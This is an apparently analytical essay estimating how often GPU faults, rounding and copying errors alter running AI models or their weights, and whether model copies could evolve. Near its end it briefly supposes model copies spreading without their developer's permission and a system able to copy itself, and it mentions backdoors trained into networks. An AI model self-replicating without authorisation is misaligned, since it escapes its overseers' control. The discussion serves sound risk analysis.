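Google's figures give a similar answer. If one chip in a thousand is defective, a server with 11 chips has a 1.1 per cent chance of containing one. If that chip makes an error every 51 days on average, it has a 0.65 per cent chance of making one during an eight-hour task. Multiplying the two chances gives an error in one task in 14,000. The estimate is rough, because 51 days is the median interval and a few chips fail far more often.

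Both calculations count every error on the server, but a server normally handles many instances at once, and one wrong number may affect only one of them. With 50 instances per server, the chance that an error affects a particular instance could be as low as one in a million. But a defect that acts throughout the task could affect all 50.

Over a month, such a server would have about a 1-in-250 chance of an incident and about a 1-in-5,000 chance of a silent error in its loaded weights. The gap is this large because miscalculations affect running state but not loaded weights.

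These estimates assume that serving resembles training. Serving uses only the forward pass, often with different number formats, so it may trigger fewer defects or different ones. ByteDance cut its incident rate by more than half by removing faulty GPUs as AEGIS found them, whereas an operator who doesn't check calculations while serving could leave a defective GPU in use for months.

### What one error does to an answer

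Researchers measure this by flipping bits in running models. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in individual GPU instructions while running six small language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. On average, one flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7 per cent of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6 per cent. Most of the affected runs crashed, typically because the flip led to an illegal memory access.

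Silent changes to the text were much rarer. The team made 3,000 further runs on each model and found 200 silent changes. That is either the total for all six models, a rate of 1.1 per cent, or the number for each model, a rate of 6.7 per cent. The results for individual bits fit the lower rate better, since for most bit positions only about 1 per cent of flips or fewer changed the text silently. The exception was the highest exponent bit, which controls a number's size. Flipping it changed the text silently in up to 24 per cent of runs on some models. One such flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

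In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per answer in either the weights or the intermediate results of larger models, with 4 to 9 billion weights. Averaged over three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 5 points on tests that require longer answers.

Later layers of a model tend to dampen a disturbance, so errors in the last three or four layers, which have few layers after them, did the most harm. On multiple-choice tests, the first token usually gives the answer, and errors after it had almost no effect. On one maths problem, flips at most points in the solution did no harm, but flips at two points spoiled up to 10 per cent of attempts. Huang and colleagues suspect that the rest of the reasoning depends on the tokens at those points, which may be numbers used in the calculation.

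Single-bit flips are convenient to test but aren't typical of hardware errors. In circuit simulations by Tung and colleagues, most values corrupted by bit flips had more than one flipped bit. When Huang and colleagues flipped two bits in the same weight, one model's average accuracy was about two points lower than with a single flip. A defective GPU can also repeat its errors, so these experiments probably understate the damage a defective GPU can do.

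### How long an error lasts

A miscalculation disappears after the current step unless it changes the current token or the KV cache. An error in the cache can influence every later token in the conversation. The effect is usually small. When Huang and colleagues flipped bits directly in the cache, accuracy on a science test fell by 0.23 to 0.78 points. But the effect varied widely between layers. In one model, accuracy was 82.5 per cent after flips in layer 8 and 73.3 per cent after flips in layer 9.

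An error in the cache can also reach other instances. If many requests begin with the same instructions, vLLM computes that part of the cache once and every request reads the same copy. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped one bit in such a shared block and sent 100 requests, one after another. They repeated this 240 times with two models. The share of changed answers stayed about the same from the first request to the last. Flipping the highest bit of the mantissa, the part of a number that holds its digits, changed about half of the answers. In a separate test, flips never affected requests that began with different instructions.

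The number of changed answers therefore depends on how long the block stays in memory. The follow-up paper, *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), cites a cloud provider's records in which 99 per cent of cached blocks were last reused within 97 seconds. Blocks that held standing instructions were reused for up to 20 hours.

A changed answer may still be correct. In the follow-up, Yamamoto and Matsuura looked only at questions that the model answered correctly without a bit flip, then flipped the highest mantissa bit of a number in the shared block.

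| Test | Correct answers that changed | Share of the changed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 6.0% |
| Trivia | 0.5% | 59% |

The trivia test has short answers, so a change is more likely to alter the answer and not just its wording. (The last figure falls to 47 per cent if misspelled and reworded answers count as correct.) Nearly all the damage occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway when asked 16 times, so mistakes caused by a flip are hard to tell from its usual ones.

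### A research agent with faulty numbers

The closest thing to a real case is an experiment by Yi and colleagues. They saved wrong numbers produced by GPUs that had failed during training and gave them to AI agents running on healthy hardware. When they ran an agent's own model on a faulty GPU, all 220 requests triggered vLLM's alarm for invalid numbers, so that corruption wasn't silent.

In the main test, a neural network predicted which of 2,009 compounds would block a potassium channel in the heart, a common safety problem for drugs. An agent then either chose the 402 highest-scoring compounds for measurement or decided which compounds could skip a laboratory test. Of 96 requests with faulty predictions, 39 ended in a different decision, although the agents had applied their instructions correctly.

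After an agent had read the faulty predictions, replacing the file with a correct one fixed none of the 39 decisions, because the wrong numbers were still in the agent's context. Restoring the agent's whole state from before it read the file fixed all 39. The restoration added about 29,000 tokens per request to the 44,000 the agent had already used.

The 39 changed decisions came from GPUs known to be faulty, so they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The effect also depends on the task. In a literature-search test, Yi and colleagues included cases without first checking whether the faulty numbers had changed the search results. The agents cited different sentences in 5 of 382 comparisons between faulty and healthy runs, and in 8 of 382 comparisons between two healthy runs.

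### Rounding on healthy hardware

Rounding can make even healthy runs differ when the order of additions changes. For example, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the processor adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 = 258.

Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect how the GPU divides up its sums. The resulting difference is tiny, but it can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost equally likely, and every later token then depends on the new choice. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that changing the batch altered 11 per cent of the programming answers and 17 per cent of the replies to medical questions that the model was instructed to refuse. A bit flip altered 13 and 17 per cent respectively. The batch change made none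 of the programming answers or medical replies wrong, but it made 1.5 per cent of answers wrong on the reasoning test, compared with 3.8 per cent for a flip.

Rounding matters more than hardware faults because it happens all the time. A one-minute answer on 11 accelerators uses 0.18 GPU-hours, so at ByteDance's rate its chance of a hardware incident is about one in 10 million. Even if every incident changed the answer, a change of batch would alter programming answers about a million times as often. This comparison uses one small model that always picked the most likely token. When the server picks tokens at random, this creates far more variation than either rounding or hardware faults.

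Using different machines or settings adds to these differences. Yi and colleagues ran the same search on two healthy GPUs to find the ten closest matches for each of 2,638 blood cells. The GPUs listed different matches for 174 cells, and the disagreement disappeared when the team turned off 16-bit rounding of intermediate sums. In training, the order of additions can depend on how the machines are connected, so a new network layout can lead to slightly different weights.

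### Software bugs

A software bug can corrupt running state without any hardware fault. vLLM finds shared cache blocks by a key computed from the text. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite research showing that if two texts produce the same key, a request can read blocks that belong to a different prompt. ECC and per-block checksums would miss this because the blocks are intact. It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use.

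One firmware bug caused four-fifths of the stored-file errors in CERN's five-week test. Bugs may cause a similar share of errors in running state, but that is only an analogy. A bug can affect every server that runs the same version of the software, so it can give many instances the same error. A defective GPU affects the instances on its own server, and separate hardware faults tend to cause different errors.

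### What later instances inherit

Some changes in running state outlive the instance.

| Where the change is | How long it lasts | Who can inherit it |
|---|---|---|
| One instance's KV cache | Until the server clears or recomputes the cache | Nobody, unless it changes the text |
| A shared cache block | Until the server clears the block, possibly many hours | Every instance with the same opening text |
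| Conversation text | As long as someone keeps the text | Any instance that continues the conversation |
| Saved notes and files | Until someone corrects or deletes them | Any instance that reads them |
| Text used for training | As long as the trained weights are in use | Every copy of the new weights |

Text doesn't record why a token changed, so later instances inherit a change caused by rounding in the same way as one caused by a defective GPU. Rounding changes tokens far more often than hardware errors do, so it probably accounts for nearly all the accidental differences that pass between instances through text. A hardware error is more likely to make an answer wrong, but on the reasoning test it was less than three times as likely, which is far too little to offset a millionfold difference in frequency.

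Weights that change during use are the hardest part of running state to check, because each update replaces the old weights and no earlier hash applies to the new ones. An error in computing an update can also leave little trace in the usual measurements. Yi and colleagues put errors from a faulty GPU into one update of a small neural network and continued training on healthy hardware. In one run, the loss matched that of an undisturbed run bit for bit over 63 updates, but 30,411 weights and all 1,017 of the network's predictions differed. Any copy made from those weights would inherit the differences.

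## Are these rates high enough for copies to evolve?

These rates are almost certainly too low for copies to evolve if operators check the weights against a master copy. With a 32-bit checksum on every copy, a population would need about a trillion copies of the reference model to get one unnoticed change per round of copying. Without checks, 200 copies might be enough, but most changes would be neutral or harmful, and later copies would inherit them only if the altered copies were copied.

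### The argument that digital copies hardly mutate

*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) lists three requirements for evolution: replication, variation, and differences in how successfully the variants reproduce. Some writers on the far future argue that computers can practically eliminate variation. They imagine space probes that travel from star to star and build copies of themselves, each carrying an AI and a huge store of data. An extra instruction about what to do after the journey might add only a billionth to the total, so it would hardly slow the probes down, but it would be useless if mutation removed it along the way. These writers argue that software can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which makes significant mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

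*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) applies the same reasoning to institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It argues that such institutions could preserve a detailed description of their values for millions or even billions of years. The chance that random damage changes most of the stored copies falls exponentially with the number of copies. The institutions can also protect calculations by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. The hardware needed per operation then grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Operators rarely do this today because ordinary hardware is reliable enough.

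### Majority votes for a billion years

*AGI and Lock-in* links to a calculation of the storage needed to keep a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) intact for a billion years. The calculation assumes about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, or about 640 FIT per megabit. This is cautious, because the data from Google's servers suggested an upper limit of about 1 FIT per megabit for soft errors.

In this scheme, a computer stores every bit several times and once a day resets each group of copies to its majority value. Let p be the chance that any one copy flips in a day. With three copies, the group goes wrong if two flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is 3p². With five copies, three have to flip, and there are ten ways to choose them, so the chance is 10p³. A petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and a billion years has 3.65 × 10¹¹ days.

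| Copies of each bit | Chance that a group goes wrong in a day | Result for a petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 99.6% of bits have flipped at least once |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻²² | About 2 million wrong bits |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻³² | A 1-in-10,000 chance of any wrong bit |

The calculation also allows for accidents that destroy a whole storage site. It assumes that each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of being lost on any day and that the owner replaces it within a day. With five sites, the chance of losing all of them on the same day at some point in a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage, or 25 terabytes for the reference model. That storage costs little compared with the 11 accelerators needed to run one copy. Using this method to protect everything a civilisation ever stored would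 cost far more.

### What happens if errors are not independent

Multiplying p by itself is valid only if the copies fail independently. *AGI and Lock-in* considers this a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for large accidents, such as a meteor hitting a computer. But field data show that small errors cluster too. On the Delta supercomputer, a calculation that assumed that bits flip independently underestimated uncorrectable memory errors by a factor of about 15 billion.

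Those errors occurred within single machines, and copies on separate machines should have fewer failures in common. But those machines can still share a design fault, as some of the NetApp and CERN disks did.

Majority voting can't correct a flip whose cause also changes the same bit in a majority of the copies on the same day. Let c be the share of flips like this. An unprotected petabyte would have about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ flips in a billion years, so c would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ to keep the chance of a wrong bit below 1 per cent. If c were one in a quadrillion, about 44 bits would end up wrong over that time. If it were one in a million, the reference model alone would gain about 0.04 wrong bits a year.

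No one seems to have measured c for copies on separate machines, so the calculated 99.99 per cent chance of success is unreliable. The broader claim is more reliable, because operators can use a hash instead of a vote, and then they need only one intact copy. A shared fault that damaged all five copies would destroy the data, but it would create an unnoticed variant only if it also replaced the hash with one that matched the damaged data. Keeping the hash and the copies on different kinds of hardware makes that very unlikely.

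### The error threshold

Too many errors can also prevent evolution by destroying useful information faster than selection can preserve it. According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, Eigen described this in 1971 as a limit on how much information a genome can store at a given mutation rate.

In the simplest version, a population contains an original and many altered variants. The original produces σ copies for every copy that a variant produces. A share e⁻ᵁ of the original's copies are perfect, and the rest become variants. If we ignore the tiny chance that a second error restores the original, its numbers relative to the variants change by a factor of σe⁻ᵁ in each round. The original therefore persists only if σe⁻ᵁ is greater than 1, which means

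U < ln σ.

If it persists, its share of the population settles at (σe⁻ᵁ − 1) ÷ (σ − 1). For copies of a model, U counts damaging events, not changed bits.

For copying the reference model, the lower of the earlier estimates was 0.005 events without checks, or about 10⁻¹² with a 32-bit CRC.

- At U = 0.005, the original needs an advantage of at least 0.5 per cent. With a 10 per cent advantage it would make up about 95 per cent of the population, and with a 1 per cent advantage about half. With a 0.1 per cent advantage it would disappear.
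- At U = 10⁻¹², an advantage of one part in a trillion is enough.

*Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* explains that Eigen also used the condition to calculate a maximum genome length. If the original were copied twice as often as the variants, U could be as high as ln 2, or about 0.69. At 0.005 events per terabyte, an unchecked file would reach that limit at almost 140 terabytes.

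Once U passes the threshold, the population loses the original and drifts through other sequences, according to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*. That might not be serious for a model. If the original's advantage over the variants that replaced it was only 0.1 per cent, the difference may be too small for anyone to notice.

The threshold also depends on what the variants are like. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* notes that most studies unrealistically assume a single best sequence and no lethal changes. It also distinguishes the threshold from Muller's ratchet, the chance loss of the least damaged individuals, which occurs only in finite populations. An operator who keeps a verified master copy can reverse either kind of loss by copying it again.

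### How many altered copies are there?

The mutation rate of unchecked copying is well below the error threshold for any change that does noticeable harm, and the rate of checked copying is far below it. At such low rates, the number of variants limits evolution. A population that makes N copies in a round produces about N × U altered copies.

An altered copy can contribute to evolution only if it is copied in turn. If every copy comes from one master, altered copies have no descendants, so the supply of inherited changes is zero however many copies there are. The number of copies, N, should therefore include only those that may later be copied.

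Let b be the share of altered copies that would be copied more often than the original. Nobody seems to have measured b for random damage to a model's weights. Experiments with running models suggest that it is small, since most single flips had no visible effect and flips reduced accuracy on average. Copying errors may be more harmful than single flips, because a damaged 64-kilobyte region holds about 65,000 8-bit weights. Even an improved copy would not be copied more often unless somebody noticed the improvement and chose to copy that file.

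Useful variants can also disappear by chance while they are rare. In the standard model of a population of constant size, a variant that is copied 1 per cent more often than the others has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading. The table uses that figure and assumes, for illustration, that one altered copy in a million has such an advantage.

| U per round | Where it comes from | Copies needed for one altered copy per round | Rounds until a useful variant spreads, with a million copies |
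|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Copying without checks | 200 | 10,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 30 days in accelerator memory | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | Copying with a 32-bit CRC | 1 trillion | 5 × 10¹³ |

If the population made unchecked copies once a day, 10,000 rounds would take about 27 years. In the second row, each round lasts 30 days, and the wait would be about 20,000 years. With a CRC and daily copying, it would be about 137 billion years, roughly ten times the age of the universe.

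If b were one in a thousand, all these times would be a thousand times shorter. Unchecked copying would then produce a successful variant every ten days, but checked copying would still take over 100 million years, so the value of b matters mainly for unchecked copies.

A million copies is also a large population for a model of this size. Storing them would take an exabyte, and running them would take 11 million accelerators. Smaller models could have larger populations, but each copy would have fewer bits and so proportionally fewer errors.

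### Accidental mutation in computer viruses

Computer viruses copy themselves in large numbers, often without checking the result, so they offer real examples of mutation in software. The best-documented cases are macro viruses, small programs that spread inside documents, mainly Microsoft Word files in the 1990s.

Chess's *Mushy Mutating Macros* contrasts macro viruses with viruses in machine code, the instructions that a processor executes directly. Changing a bit or two of a machine-code virus usually breaks it, because almost every byte matters. Macro viruses tolerate more changes because they contain comments, rarely used sections and often several copies of the code that spreads them. Corruption had created virtually all of the more than 70 variants of a macro virus called NPAD. About half of NPAD's 100 lines were rarely executed and had nothing to do with spreading, so damage there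 did not stop it.

Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* gives further reasons why damaged macro viruses survive. Word's macro language allows a program to ignore lines that cause errors, and the commands that copy the virus take up only a few lines. Some viruses also kept spreading after losing whole macros. A bug in WM/Rapi left out several of its macros when a user saved a document in a particular way. The shorter version still spread, then lost more macros and became stable. WM/Dzt normally had two macros but could spread with only one. Some anti-virus programs created the one-macro version when they mistook the other macro for part of a different virus and deleted it.

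The number of variants overstates how much the viruses evolved. Bontchev counts a set of macros as a new virus if it differs from existing ones and can keep spreading, even if it behaves the same way. Other damaged versions, which Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) calls "non-viable devolved" viruses, could not spread at all.

A few accidental changes did help a virus. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a corrupted version of the Windows virus W95/CIH that most scanners missed. It could still spread because the damage was in a part it did not need. They also report that an error in Word created thousands of macro virus variants. According to *The Macro Virus infestation*, software translated the virus Wazzu.A into a Word 97 virus when someone opened and saved an infected document, probably in a test version of Office 97, and the new form spread worldwide.

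None of these accounts traces a variant to a hardware fault. Bugs in Word, in the viruses and in anti-virus programs caused several of the changes, and Chess suspects that a software bug also caused much of the random corruption. The cases show that unchecked copying of damage-tolerant software can produce inherited variants, but they give no mutation rate.

They also show little sign of new abilities. In 2011, Iliopoulos and colleagues wrote that self-evolving malware had yet to appear, partly because code is brittle. For complex abilities to evolve, 10 to 40 per cent of mutations should ideally be neutral, but standard machine code for PCs tolerates changes in only a fraction of a per cent of its instructions. In artificial-life systems such as Avida, between several per cent and tens of per cent of mutations leave a working program.

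Model weights appear much more tolerant than machine code, so brittleness probably isn't what stops them from evolving. They also spread differently from viruses. A virus contains the code that copies it, so some mutations directly change how well it spreads. But separate software usually copies model weights, and it copies a damaged file as easily as an intact one. A change in the weights affects copying only if it changes the model's behaviour enough to influence whoever decides what to copy, which could in principle be the model itself.

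### Machines that build machines

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-replicating probes would eventually stop working even if their software never changed. He compares a probe's machinery to ribosomes, which build the proteins in cells. Ribosomes are partly made of protein, so they help build their own successors. If they make too many mistakes, each generation is less accurate than the last, until the process collapses. If they are accurate enough, the error rate stabilizes, as it does in living cells.

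In Kowald's simple model of the collapse, probes lose 5 per cent of their quality with each generation. Replication slows as quality falls and stops at 10 per cent of the original, which happens after 45 generations because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. If each generation travels five light years, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000.

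The model assumes that losses accumulate, so it isn't evidence that accumulation is inevitable. Kowald agrees that engineers could build probes accurate enough to avoid the problem. He argues that they wouldn't want to, because extra accuracy requires more inspection and equipment, which slows replication, and people care more about nearby stars that probes could reach within a human lifetime.

The argument applies to manufactured parts, and Kowald says the decline happens without any bits changing. Today's AI systems do not build the chips they run on, and a server with worn hardware can still load a perfect file. The economic part of his argument has a closer parallel in computing, where operators sometimes skip checks to save time. But hashing a weight file is quick, so skipping it should be much less tempting than skipping a full inspection of a spacecraft's parts.

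If AI systems ever ran the factories that made their own hardware, their declining accuracy could also lead to more defective processors. That would raise the rate of wrong calculations, and checks on stored files would not catch these errors.

### Correct bits and changed behaviour

Some critics accept that codes can preserve bits but deny that this preserves an AI system's behaviour, because each level of a computer system has its own kinds of error. Redundant copies and checksums deal with damaged bits, but they would not detect a malicious program that arrived intact, or a hidden response that an attacker had trained into a neural network. At higher levels it is also less clear what counts as an error, so there may be no correct version to compare with.

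The objection is strongest for systems that keep learning. If a system changes its own weights or code as it learns, a comparison with the original will flag every change, including the useful ones. The critics add that checking a change's effects takes time and may need more computing than making the change. Harmful effects could spread before anyone detected them, and the changes that escaped detection would be the ones that survived. They also argue that a more flexible rival could outcompete a system that kept restoring itself to its original state.

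Defenders of digital stability concede part of this. *AGI and Lock-in* states that error correction would not rule out changes in values, because an AGI would have to learn facts and adapt to new situations. It suggests several other safeguards:

- Operators could restart a fresh copy of the original system whenever an important decision came up and tell it only what it needed to know.
- They could regularly reset systems that do routine tasks.
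- They could ask many systems with slightly different experiences to vote, which would remove changes that were effectively random.

The last safeguard, like voting among stored copies, depends on independence. Systems that descend from the same weights and learn from similar material could all drift in the same direction, and a vote would then confirm the change. Fresh copies avoid accumulated drift, but they could share a flaw in the original. The essay also notes that its analysis cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

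The critics are right that a hash can't show whether a system still behaves as intended. But their argument is about learning and attacks, and is no reason to expect more hardware errors. The stronger claim, that no method could ever control the effects of learning, is much harder to support, because an operator who keeps the original can undo changes in the system, though not their effects on the outside world.

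### Deliberate change

Developers already change AI systems far more than hardware errors do. If fine-tuning, a short period of extra training for a particular purpose, changed only one weight in a hundred, it would change 10 billion weights in the reference model. Silent memory errors affect about one loaded copy in 5,000 during a month. Even if each error corrupted a 64-kilobyte region, they would change an average of about 13 weights per copy, nearly a billion times fewer.

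Training adjusts weights in a direction that should improve the model's results, whereas a hardware error changes them regardless of the effect. Developers then test the new versions and choose which to release, so they supply both the variation and much of the selection. Chess similarly expected that people would deliberately write the most important new macro viruses, while accidental variants would add to the total.

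Saved notes also vary without any change to the weights. Each task can add thousands of words to them, while the estimated chance of a silent hardware error during an eight-hour task is about one in 20,000.

Hardware errors would matter most in a population if nobody retrained the weights, copies were made from other copies, and the software never checked a hash. These conditions might hold for copies that spread without their developer's permission. The estimate of 0.005 to 0.02 damaging events per copy could then apply, and later copies could inherit the altered weights. But a system able to copy itself could probably also compute a hash, and its saved notes would still vary much faster than its weights.
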